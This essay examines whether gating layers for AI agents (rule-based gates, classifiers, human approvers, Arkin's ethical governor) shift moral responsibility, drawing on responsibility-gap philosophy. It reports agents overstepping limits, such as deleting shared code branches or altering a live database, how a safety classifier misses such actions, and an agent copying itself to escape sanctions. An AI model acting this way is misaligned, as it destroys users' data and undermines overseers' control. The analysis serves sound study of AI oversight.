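# Does inserting a gating layer shift moral responsibility for the failures of autonomous AI?

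## What is a gating layer, and what is moral responsibility for a failure?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages, moving money or changing a database. A gating layer, or gate, is a component that receives each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person before it takes effect. Companies install gates because agents make mistakes, some of them hard to undo. But gates also fail, and when an agent does harm with a gate in place, it is harder to tell who is responsible. The company that deployed the agent can argue in its defence that somebody wrote the gate's rules and that somebody may have approved the action, and it is not obvious how much either fact should count.

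In a hypothetical case, a company runs an agent with access to its customer database. The agent may read the database but may not delete tables (a table holds all the records of one kind, such as customers' addresses). It must ask an engineer before doing anything else there. One night a clean-up job meant to remove old test entries destroys the records of several thousand real customers.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, lists such cases from the company's incident log. One agent attempted changes to a live database. Another, asked to clean up old branches of code, deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies.

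### From proposed action to result

A gate is, put exactly, a function. It takes a proposed action together with its context and returns one of three results. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a program for running agents under the control of a host application, define a function of this form:

$$\text{gate}(t, a, s, p) \in \{\text{ALLOW}, \text{DENY}, \text{PROMPT}\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool the agent tries to use, $a$ the details it fills in for that tool, $s$ the system's state at that moment, and $p$ the policy (the rules in force). PROMPT refers the action to a person. In the invented case, a request to read a customer's address returns ALLOW, a command to delete a table returns DENY, and a command to change an address returns PROMPT. Context can change the result. When Agentao runs in read-only mode, an attempt to write to a file returns DENY even if another rule would allow it.

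Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, defines almost the same function for a specification from APort Technologies, but with ESCALATE instead of PROMPT and a signed log entry for every result. The two designs differ on actions that no rule covers. Under Uchibeke's specification, a kind of action with no policy returns DENY. In Agentao, a known tool that no rule mentions returns PROMPT if it is marked as requiring confirmation, and ALLOW otherwise. In both designs, a person chose what happens when no rule applies.

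Uchibeke also acknowledges that such a gate does not stop a permitted action with unintended side effects, and that it works only if the surrounding software consults it before every action.

### Rules, models and people

Many gates consist of fixed rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes three types of rules. The program first checks the rules that deny an action, then those that ask a person, then those that allow it, and applies the first one that matches. Because the program, rather than the AI model, enforces these rules, an instruction to the model may change what it attempts but not what it can do.

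Fixed rules are predictable, but their quality depends on their author. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into gates, points out that hand-made rules move the bottleneck from the model to the engineer who must write and maintain them. A gate without judgement also enforces a defective rule exactly as written. A language model can write the rules too. In the system that *Sapien* (2026) presents, a model drafts a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work. The system sends blocked actions back to the agent for another try because, the paper argues, referring them to the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto a human.

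Other gates are learned models. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, which Anthropic describes as a substitute for a human approver. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission for more than the user had granted.

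The third kind of gate leaves the decision to a person. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans agent-written code for sensitive operations, such as writing to a database, and, if it finds one, pauses until someone approves it. The deployer can also configure the system to approve actions automatically, in which case an action can pass the approval step without anyone looking at it.

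Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was testing its own product. A careful human reviewer with time to spare may still be the safest of the three, as intuition suggests. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default on several of its paid plans.

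Designers combine these kinds of gate. *Think Before You Act* (2026) pairs programmed checks of the facts with a learned model that must reach a set level of probability before an action goes ahead. Claude Code applies fixed rules and then its classifier, and it falls back on human approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### The people around a gate

Human involvement is often described by its position relative to a "loop", in terms long used in the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called a weapon human-in-the-loop if it can select targets and use force only on a human command, human-on-the-loop if it acts by itself but an operator can override it, and human-out-of-the-loop if it acts without human input. The report added that some human-on-the-loop weapons are effectively out-of-the-loop because the supervision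 is so limited.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test: would the system have produced its result if the person had done nothing? If not, the person is in the loop. If so, but the person could have stepped in to stop or change the result, the person is on the loop. A compulsory signature puts someone in the loop however routine the signing has become, whereas a thirty-second window for a veto puts them on it. (Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a "gate". Here the word always means the component.)

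By this test, whether a human is in the loop depends on the decision. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The same driver has a different role in each decision. Even for the braking, someone who can adjust its sensitivity in advance, and readjust it after seeing how the car behaves, has what they call anticipatory control. The engineer in the database case is likewise in the loop for changing an address and out of it for reading one. Someone who writes the rules and revises them with experience is in a similar position to the person who adjusts the brakes. We should therefore ask whether a human was in the loop for the action that did the damage, rather than for the agent as a whole.

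A gated agent involves at least six parties. The model developer trained the agent's AI model, and the gate maker built the gating software. The rule author decided which actions the gate allows, blocks or refers to the approver, who decides on the referred actions. The deployer put the agent to work, and the user gave it the task. European Union law, whose terms Baum and Laux borrow, makes a coarser distinction between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use. A deployer uses the system under their own authority.

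One person or firm often has several of these roles. For Claude Code, Anthropic is both the model developer and the gate maker, and it wrote the classifier's default criteria for blocking actions. A company that deploys the agent can add rules that its staff cannot override, and its administrators can forbid the mode that skips the approval prompts. Individual programmers can write rules too. When a programmer answers a prompt with "Yes, don't ask again", the program saves a standing rule for that command in that project. The programmer who approved the command is then also a rule author, quite possibly without thinking of it that way.

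### Senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "loop". Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes three of its senses using the example of a scientist who carries a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and disapproval or punishment would be fitting. She also has a responsibility to check her tubes for cracks, whether or not anything breaks. This third sense is forward-looking and refers to a duty that comes with a role. The engineer and the rule author have such duties before any records disappear.

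Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility always requires causal responsibility, which they understand broadly enough to include someone who only gave the order. Gates make this view somewhat harder to defend, because a rule author who forgot a rule did nothing on the night of the clean-up, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to prevent a harm is a way of causing it. Most of them accept that people can be responsible for what they fail to do, whether or not such failures are causes.

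Moral responsibility for a past harm includes both answerability and blameworthiness, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. An answerable person owes others an explanation and a justification, and can owe these without having done anything wrong. A blameworthy person is a fitting target of blame because of a fault. The quality of an answerable person's answer bears on whether they are also blameworthy. Suppose the customers ask the engineer why their records are gone. She might offer a justification, saying that the deletion was right because those customers had asked for it. She would then be denying that there was a fault. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that the deletion was wrong but resisting blame because the request on her screen named a different table. If she has neither a justification nor an excuse, she may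 be blameworthy as well as answerable.

Liability is a separate, legal matter. If a person or company is liable, the law can punish them or make them pay compensation. Those who are liable are often also to blame, but not always, since some legal rules impose liability for an act regardless of intention or negligence.

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* sets out a standard but partial account of control, which is that the person could have acted otherwise. For example, an engineer can refuse an action only when the gate refers it to her.

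The knowledge condition concerns what the person was aware of, and philosophers disagree about how much awareness it requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether a blameworthy person must have realised that the conduct was wrong, or only have been able to realise it. This matters for gates because hardly anyone who sets one up foresees the particular accident that later gets through. This report adopts the weaker reading, on which it is enough that the person knew or should have known what might happen, so people who set up gates can still be blamed for such accidents. Some philosophers argue that with autonomous systems there may be no one who meets both conditions, and they call the result a responsibility gap.

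### Four things "shift" can mean

To judge whether a gate shifts responsibility, we compare the deployer running the agent with no gate to the deployer running the same agent behind one. Responsibility might *move* from the deployer to the engineer who approved the clean-up. It might be *shared*, with the deployer keeping part of it and the engineer, the rule author and the gate maker taking the rest. It might be *added*, so that the engineer becomes responsible and the deployer remains as responsible as without the gate. Or it might be *lost*, if the gate gives the deployer a good excuse and nobody else meets the conditions for blame.

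A loss of responsibility, where no one is responsible, is easy to confuse with difficulty in finding the person who is. In Lauwaert and Oimann's example, someone steps in chewing gum on the street. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand, even though no one will ever learn who it was. A badly documented gate could likewise leave the company's customers unable to identify the person responsible, even though that person exists.

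The answer may also depend on the sense of responsibility. A contract can move liability from the deployer to the gate maker, but it does not by itself end the deployer's duty to give its customers an explanation, or transfer any fault in how the deployer ran the agent.

The details of the failure matter too. The lost customer records could have come about in any of these ways:

1. No rule covered the action. The agent shortened the storage period for old entries in a separate storage service, which nobody had thought of as part of the database. The gate's default for unlisted services was to allow, and the next clean-up run deleted the records.
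2. A rule existed, but the gate failed to apply it. The clean-up included a command to delete a table, and a programming fault in the gate let the command through.
3. The engineer approved. The clean-up emptied a table without deleting the table itself, so the gate referred the command to the engineer, who said yes.
4. A manager had switched the gate off. Waiting for approvals was holding up a project, so the manager disabled the gate for a week, and during that week the agent deleted the table.
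5. The gate blocked a step that would have saved the data. The faulty clean-up was an old scheduled job that took its instructions from a small table of its own. The agent detected the error and tried to delete that small table to stop the job. The gate blocked the deletion, as its rules required, and the job ran.

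## Why do some philosophers say that no one is responsible for what an autonomous system does?

Matthias named this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for what machines do. The operator is responsible for the results if a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual transfers responsibility from the maker to the operator because it tells her what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. For example, a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

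Sometimes no one is responsible for what an autonomous system does. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a rover through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody did anything wrong, and society absorbs the loss.

Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict what it will do.
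2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully anticipate.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control its particular actions.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for those actions, and nobody else had more control than they did.

One of his cases involves AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. Sony never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on.

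To support the second and third steps, Matthias goes through the ways of building such machines. An engineer can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system. She cannot read the rules in a neural network, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights, but she can test it before release. If the network goes on learning by trial and error after release, those tests go out of date. Some errors then become unavoidable, because the machine learns by making them.

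Most of today's AI agents do not fit that last description, since their language model usually keeps the same weights from one task to the next. But the argument depends less on learning than Matthias's wording suggests. An agent's deployer still cannot predict its particular actions, because nobody can read a list of rules off the weights and what the agent does depends on the files and messages it comes across.

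Matthias rejects having a person check the machine's work as a solution. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, he writes that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. In other cases, the machine is too fast to supervise or has information that the supervisor lacks. The footnote's objection applies only partly to a gate, which can refer a few actions to a person and let the rest through. Matthias also does not think that society will give up such machines, so he concludes that morality and law must find some way to deal with the gap.

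### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks whom we should put on trial. The AI acts for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. If a human pilot had done it, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead deserve to know who is responsible and why the deaths happened.

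The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk by using it. More importantly for Sparrow, a truly autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

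The commander looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning covers weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he includes the autonomous weapons of 2007 among them. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different. The officer's orders influence its choice but don't determine it, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to punish her for what it does.

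The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, so it would have to be able to suffer, and its suffering would have to matter to us. If we discovered that we had punished the wrong machine, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. Losing one that did would be as bad as losing a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

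Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are not responsible for what they do. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because either no one is responsible for the victims' deaths or an officer is punished for something she could not control.

This argument is weakest in its claim that the commander is not responsible. Sparrow needs a kind of autonomy that goes beyond unpredictability, and he admits that its nature must remain "somewhat mysterious". Without it, his own artillery example implies that the officer is responsible. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, traces the worry about responsibility gaps to this habit of crediting machines with independent agency. He prefers to see automated systems as partners in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage. A company's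 AI agent works on a task someone gave it, with access someone granted, so it seems to fit Nyholm's description better than Sparrow's.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose holding AI systems themselves to account without settling whether they can suffer. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it if the owners do not appear to defend a claim. Similarly, a court could seize the funds of an AI agent that is still paying its own server bills years after its owner has died. They also suggest requiring some agents to register and hold capital against the damage they may do. They acknowledge that an agent could escape a sanction by copying itself and carrying on under new credentials.

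Seizing an agent's funds could compensate its victims, but it would not make the agent blameworthy. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that there is no point in holding something responsible unless other people's reactions can affect it, and that being affected is not enough to make it responsible. A dog can feel pain, but we do not hold it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Seizing funds is most useful where no owner can be found, but in the database case there is a known company to pursue.

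### Gaps that do not depend on learning

Matthias and Sparrow are both concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call this gap in blame a *culpability gap* and argue that learning is only one of its causes. One firm builds a self-driving car, others supply its software, its data comes partly from other people's driving, and public agencies set its standards and license its driver. A crash may occur that better behaviour would have avoided but that no individual could reasonably have predicted or prevented, so everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies produced this problem long before machine learning did.

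The second gap, in *moral accountability*, concerns the explanations that people owe one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient why the system reached it. This may be because the system is opaque or because of commercial secrecy, since companies often design their products so that outsiders cannot inspect them.

The third gap is in *public accountability*, the duty of officials to explain themselves to citizens. A case worker used to decide who received a benefit and could explain why. When an agency automates the decision, much of the discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. In some American states, contractors could not or would not explain the mistakes of the welfare systems they had built.

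The last is a gap in *active responsibility*, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. Such a gap can arise when a manager sincerely believes that reducing the bad effects of her product is not her job. Soldiers may know what the law requires but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

These distinctions are useful, but they use the word "gap" loosely. The manager has a duty and neglects it, so she may well be to blame, which is the opposite of Matthias's problem. A company that cannot explain why its agent deleted customers' records still owes them an explanation. In both cases someone has a responsibility and fails to meet it. Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in the sense of a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed.

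A gate made of fixed rules learns nothing and is perfectly predictable, but it adds another supplier and another set of decisions to the system. If responsibility gaps have partly organisational causes, even a simple gate could make one worse.

### Blame without prediction

Sceptics deny that there is a responsibility gap, or that it is a serious problem. Their replies depend on whether the supposed gap concerns causes or knowledge.

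The causal argument for a responsibility gap is that the machine's own decision comes between the person and the harm. But we often hold people responsible even when another agent's decision comes in between. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that if you sabotage someone's car, you may be responsible for the crash even though someone else was driving. They call this indirect blame. Careless engineers can be to blame in the same way for the crash of a self-driving car.

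The argument from knowledge is harder to answer, because nobody may have known what the machine was going to do. But people can be reckless or negligent without knowing that. Someone is reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of the risk but weren't. A deployer is reckless if it knows that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong files and still gives the agent access to the only copy of the customer records, however surprising the eventual accident. A deployer that never asked what the agent might delete is negligent.

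This reply does not cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care. In an answer that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and we accept this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that bridges have settled standards of care, whereas people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. That is a fair point about current practice, but it shows only that we may be unable to tell whether a deployer was negligent, not that no one is to blame.

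The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption, made in the argument for a responsibility gap, that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He argues that a commander can have the kind of control that responsibility requires without making each choice herself. More broadly, he suggests that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. If he is right, the point should extend to a company that can start, restrict and stop its agent.

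Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. This is plausible as a prediction about what people will do, but it may not answer Matthias, who would want to know whether the adapted practice was fair to the people blamed under it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more cautious, and asks the pessimists to say more precisely when gaps arise and to explain why a gap would be bad. On the second point, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. A related worry is that people will lose trust in the law if it cannot punish anyone. Gogoshin (2024), in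 *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports Königs's reply that the law can justify sanctions by their future effects, without having to show that anyone deserves to suffer, and that such sanctions could satisfy the public's desire for justice.

Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps occur, but she is sceptical about blame in general. She thinks that our practices of blaming were badly flawed before AI, and that we do not need them to get the benefits they are supposed to bring, such as responsible behaviour. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate about these gaps repeats an older dispute about the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Having no one to resent is a real loss if resentment of a wrongdoer is central to morality, but it matters much less if the point of blame is to prevent the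 next accident.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further than most sceptics and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

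The argument is valid, but whether it succeeds depends largely on how a responsibility gap is defined. Matthias says that our usual ways of finding a responsible person give an unjust result in his cases, not that blame is fitting. If a gap is a harm for which it merely *seems* that someone should be responsible, there is no contradiction. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would replace the concept with two more precise ones instead of simply dropping it.

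Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why responsibility gaps seem to exist. They say people overlook indirect blame and mistakenly assume that a terrible outcome must be somebody's fault. Sparrow encourages that assumption when he observes that a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would face trial. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody is puzzled when a young child is not to blame.

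They think the real problem is a *control gap*. An agent has one if the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may not have that ability, but its makers can try to make it behave as if it did.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that an agent has a control gap, meaning too little control, exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. In their example, a drunk driver who hits someone has a control gap because he made himself less able to respond to good reasons, such as a pedestrian in the road. A sober, careful driver who hits someone because low sun dazzles her may cause an equally terrible accident, but the risk she imposed was acceptable and she is not to blame. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, since we forgive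 some human failings that engineers could remove from a machine.

For machines, the duty to close a control gap falls on the people Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call enablers, who include designers, manufacturers and regulators. They can give a person meaningful control, use safety engineering or social control, or make the machine a moral agent, if that is possible. A gate that blocks actions is safety engineering, and one that refers actions to an approver is also an attempt at human control.

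This view is more practical than Matthias's because people can use it to decide what to do before anything goes wrong. But applying it requires deciding what risk is acceptable. There is no formula for that, and a deployer and its customers may well disagree.

### How much must anyone foresee?

In the first version of the database accident, the gate's default let the agent change a storage service that no rule covered. That case is a good test of these arguments. If nobody at the company could have predicted the sequence of events that destroyed the records, can anyone be to blame?

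If people are responsible only for the particular harms they could have foreseen, then no one is responsible for what an autonomous system does. Matthias seems to need this strict requirement, because he dismisses merely statistical foresight. He writes in a footnote that it is no use knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their optimal performance, since that does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. But this requirement would rule out almost all ordinary blame. We blame a drunk driver, who does not know whom he will hit or where, because he should have known that driving drunk might well injure someone.

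It cannot be enough, on the other hand, to foresee that *something* might go wrong. Anyone who climbs a ladder can foresee that.

A better standard is that the person could have foreseen a kind of harm, described narrowly enough to suggest a precaution. "The agent may destroy live records while it is clearing out old ones" meets this standard. The deleted code branches in Anthropic's incident log are a similar case. The description suggests keeping backups, giving the agent access only to listed services, and having the gate block whatever its rules do not mention. Nobody has to think of the storage service in particular to take these precautions. The company had already foreseen this kind of harm, since it had forbidden the agent to delete tables.

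Taking a foreseen risk is not always a fault. If the company kept tested backups and thought carefully about the default, but the backups failed the same night for an unrelated reason, it may have taken all the care anyone could reasonably ask. In that case, the loss is like that of the rover in the sandstorm. Pessimists and sceptics can disagree about whether to call it a gap or an accident, but they agree that no one is to blame. But if the company had no backups and left the default at "allow" because nobody had looked at it, it was negligent. The agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse the company, because it was a reason to take more care.

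Matthias comes close to granting this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but sets the matter aside as "a different point". Blame for carelessness is indeed distinct from blame for the resulting loss. Another company may have been equally careless without causing a loss, so perhaps the manufacturer is to blame only for its carelessness. But philosophers have the same puzzle about drunk drivers who get home safely, and they don't conclude from it that drunk driving creates a responsibility gap.

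So a person is responsible if they could have foreseen the kind of harm and failed to take a reasonable precaution against it. By this standard, Matthias's argument fails for many of the accidents that AI agents are likely to cause. It still holds where the kind of harm is new or where no reasonable precaution would have helped.

### What a gate could change

For Matthias, a gate can restore responsibility only where it restores someone's ability to predict what the system will do. A rule that reliably blocks table deletions works like a page of the operating manual, because the deployer then knows one thing the agent will not do. But the deployer is no better able to predict what the agent will do within the limits of the gate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has answered Sparrow with a more ambitious design of this kind, in which rules of engagement are built into the weapon.

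Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma for a time. He expects military competition to erode the requirement, because a weapon that has to wait for approval is at a disadvantage. He also doubts that approval settles who is responsible if the approver depends on a machine for the facts. A pilot who fires at an icon marked as an enemy relies on the software that marked it. An engineer who approves a clean-up based on the agent's own description relies on the agent in much the same way.

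On Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account, a gate could narrow one responsibility gap and widen another. A log of the gate's decisions would help the company explain what happened. But the staff who run the agent may leave safety to the people who wrote the gate's rules, while those people assume that someone is watching the agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as the remedy. It requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that someone who understands the system accept responsibility for what it does.

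Sceptics who appeal to negligence should treat a gate as one precaution among others. Installing a good one is evidence of care, and failing to install one may be negligent. But a gate can also count against the deployer, because each of its rules shows that somebody foresaw a danger. Some philosophers would add that the deployer owes the victims an explanation even if it was careful.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view implies that a gate can remove blame. If the gate reduces the risk to an acceptable level, it closes the control gap, and no one is to blame for harm that still happens. They would not regard this as a loophole, because the enablers have done what they should. But if the gate allows whatever its rules do not mention, and the risk is still too high, the control gap remains open, and the people who should have changed that default may be to blame for what it lets through.

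## Can rules fixed in advance close the responsibility gap?

Ronald Arkin's answer to Sparrow was a gate for armed robots. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and it checks every attack the software proposes.

The governor applies two sets of rules. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come mainly from the laws of war. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission, which might order the robot to attack enemy convoys in a certain area. Let $F_1, \dots, F_m$ be the prohibitions and $O_1, \dots, O_n$ the obligations, each of them true if it applies to the proposed attack. The attack can go ahead only if

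$$\neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n)$$

If no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to bystanders. It blocks the attack if even that harm would be too great for the importance of the target.

These rules do not settle who is responsible if the robot still kills the wrong people. To address this, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan added a second component, the "responsibility advisor", in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). They reply to Sparrow that cruise missiles and some other weapons already use force with some autonomy, and that most people do not consider them unethical. This misses his point, because he accepts that commanders are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable. Their better reply is that people can explicitly accept responsibility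 at every step, before anyone deploys the robot.

One reply to Matthias is that a robot with explicit rules has "beliefs" that people can inspect. On this view, the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot controlled those beliefs, so they are responsible for what it does.

### Who accepts responsibility, and how

Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to several people. Whoever authorises a mission is responsible for committing the robot to it. Whoever writes the rules is responsible for their content, and whoever translates them into code is responsible for doing so faithfully. The translation matters because badly worded rules of engagement have contributed to needless deaths even among human soldiers. Anyone who overrides a rule is responsible for what the robot does as a result.

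Before a mission, the advisor checks the operator's identity and the date of their training. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved. The operator then sees the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with reports of similar incidents, and must tick a box for each. Next, the operator sees any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

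An experimenter tested the prototype in only two scenarios, playing a naive user who logs on and tries to run a mission. The first was based on a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly displayed the obligation to fire on the fighters and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The second was based on video of an Apache helicopter firing on three men planting a bomb. The attack killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. Here the advisor displayed the operator's duties towards prisoners of war.

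The test showed that the right text appeared on the screen, but not whether real operators would read it, understand it or act differently because of it. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to compare advised with unadvised users.

### Overriding the governor

The operator can reverse the governor's result in either direction. If $g$ is true when the governor permits fire and $o$ is true when the operator overrides it, the robot can fire exactly when $g \oplus o$ is true, where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both". This gives four cases:

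| Governor | Override? | Result | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | Nobody |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | Two authorised people |
| May fire | No | Can fire | Nobody |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire | One operator |

The override in the second row could lead to an atrocity, so Arkin and colleagues make it hard to use. The operator must read and tick off an explanation of each rule that the attack would break. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations. The system also reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities, in the hope that the prospect of review will make people reconsider. Whether it does depends on what the reviewers do. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for a drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, although it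 had already admitted that the strike was a mistake.

Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the second row, so that the system can err only by not firing. Stopping the robot is much easier, because one operator can do it immediately from the console without explaining why first, as with an emergency stop.

This asymmetry makes sense where doing nothing is the safer mistake. Someone who holds fire can often still shoot later, but could not have undone the shot. The same reasoning supports requiring two people to permit a deletion and only one to stop it. It is less convincing where inaction also destroys something, as in the version of the database accident where the gate blocked the step that would have saved the customers' records.

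If we take the table literally, it also permits an attack that both the operator and the governor have refused. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor withdraws permission because the target has moved next to a hospital. If the override is still in force, the two refusals cancel out and the robot can fire. The operator would have helped to cause an attack by trying to prevent it, and would hardly be to blame. A separate stop control that always takes priority would avoid the problem.

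According to Arkin and colleagues, an override turns the robot from an autonomous machine into an extension of the soldier, so the operators must accept all responsibility for what they do with it. This is plausible if they order a particular shot, since the robot is then much like a rifle. But the design also lets an operator remove a rule. If the robot then goes on choosing its own targets, the operator's position is closer to that of Sparrow's commander.

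The manager who switched off the database gate for a week was in this second position. He did not order the agent to delete the table, and it would be odd to call the agent an extension of him for the whole week. He may still be to blame for removing a precaution against a danger the company had already identified.

### Limiting actions and choosing them

A reliable gate ensures that the agent takes only allowed actions, but it does not determine which of them the agent chooses.

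For example, the company in the database case allows its agent to read customers' addresses. The agent looks up a customer, finds two people with the same name, and gives a courier the wrong address. The courier delivers a parcel of medicine to a stranger, even though the gate worked correctly.

Arkin's governor leaves less room for such mistakes than a gate that only forbids things, because it allows an attack only when a rule requires one and no rule forbids it. But an attack that satisfies every rule can still cause harm. In one simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi nearby. The governor finds a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings, but the blast might kill the people in the taxi. The rules allow this because someone decided in advance how much harm to bystanders was acceptable for a target of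 that importance.

Responsibility for the taxi is fairly easy to assign. Whoever set the acceptable level of harm accepted that attacks like this one would sometimes kill bystanders, and the commander sent the aircraft out under that rule. The courier's parcel is harder because whoever allowed the agent to read addresses probably didn't think about customers with the same name.

Harm can also build up from actions that are each permitted. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour, and may decline unimportant requests. Suppose each refusal is defensible, but after six months the agent has turned away nearly every student who wrote to her. A gate that evaluates one message at a time would not have blocked any of those refusals. A limit on refusals might help, but only if someone had anticipated this pattern.

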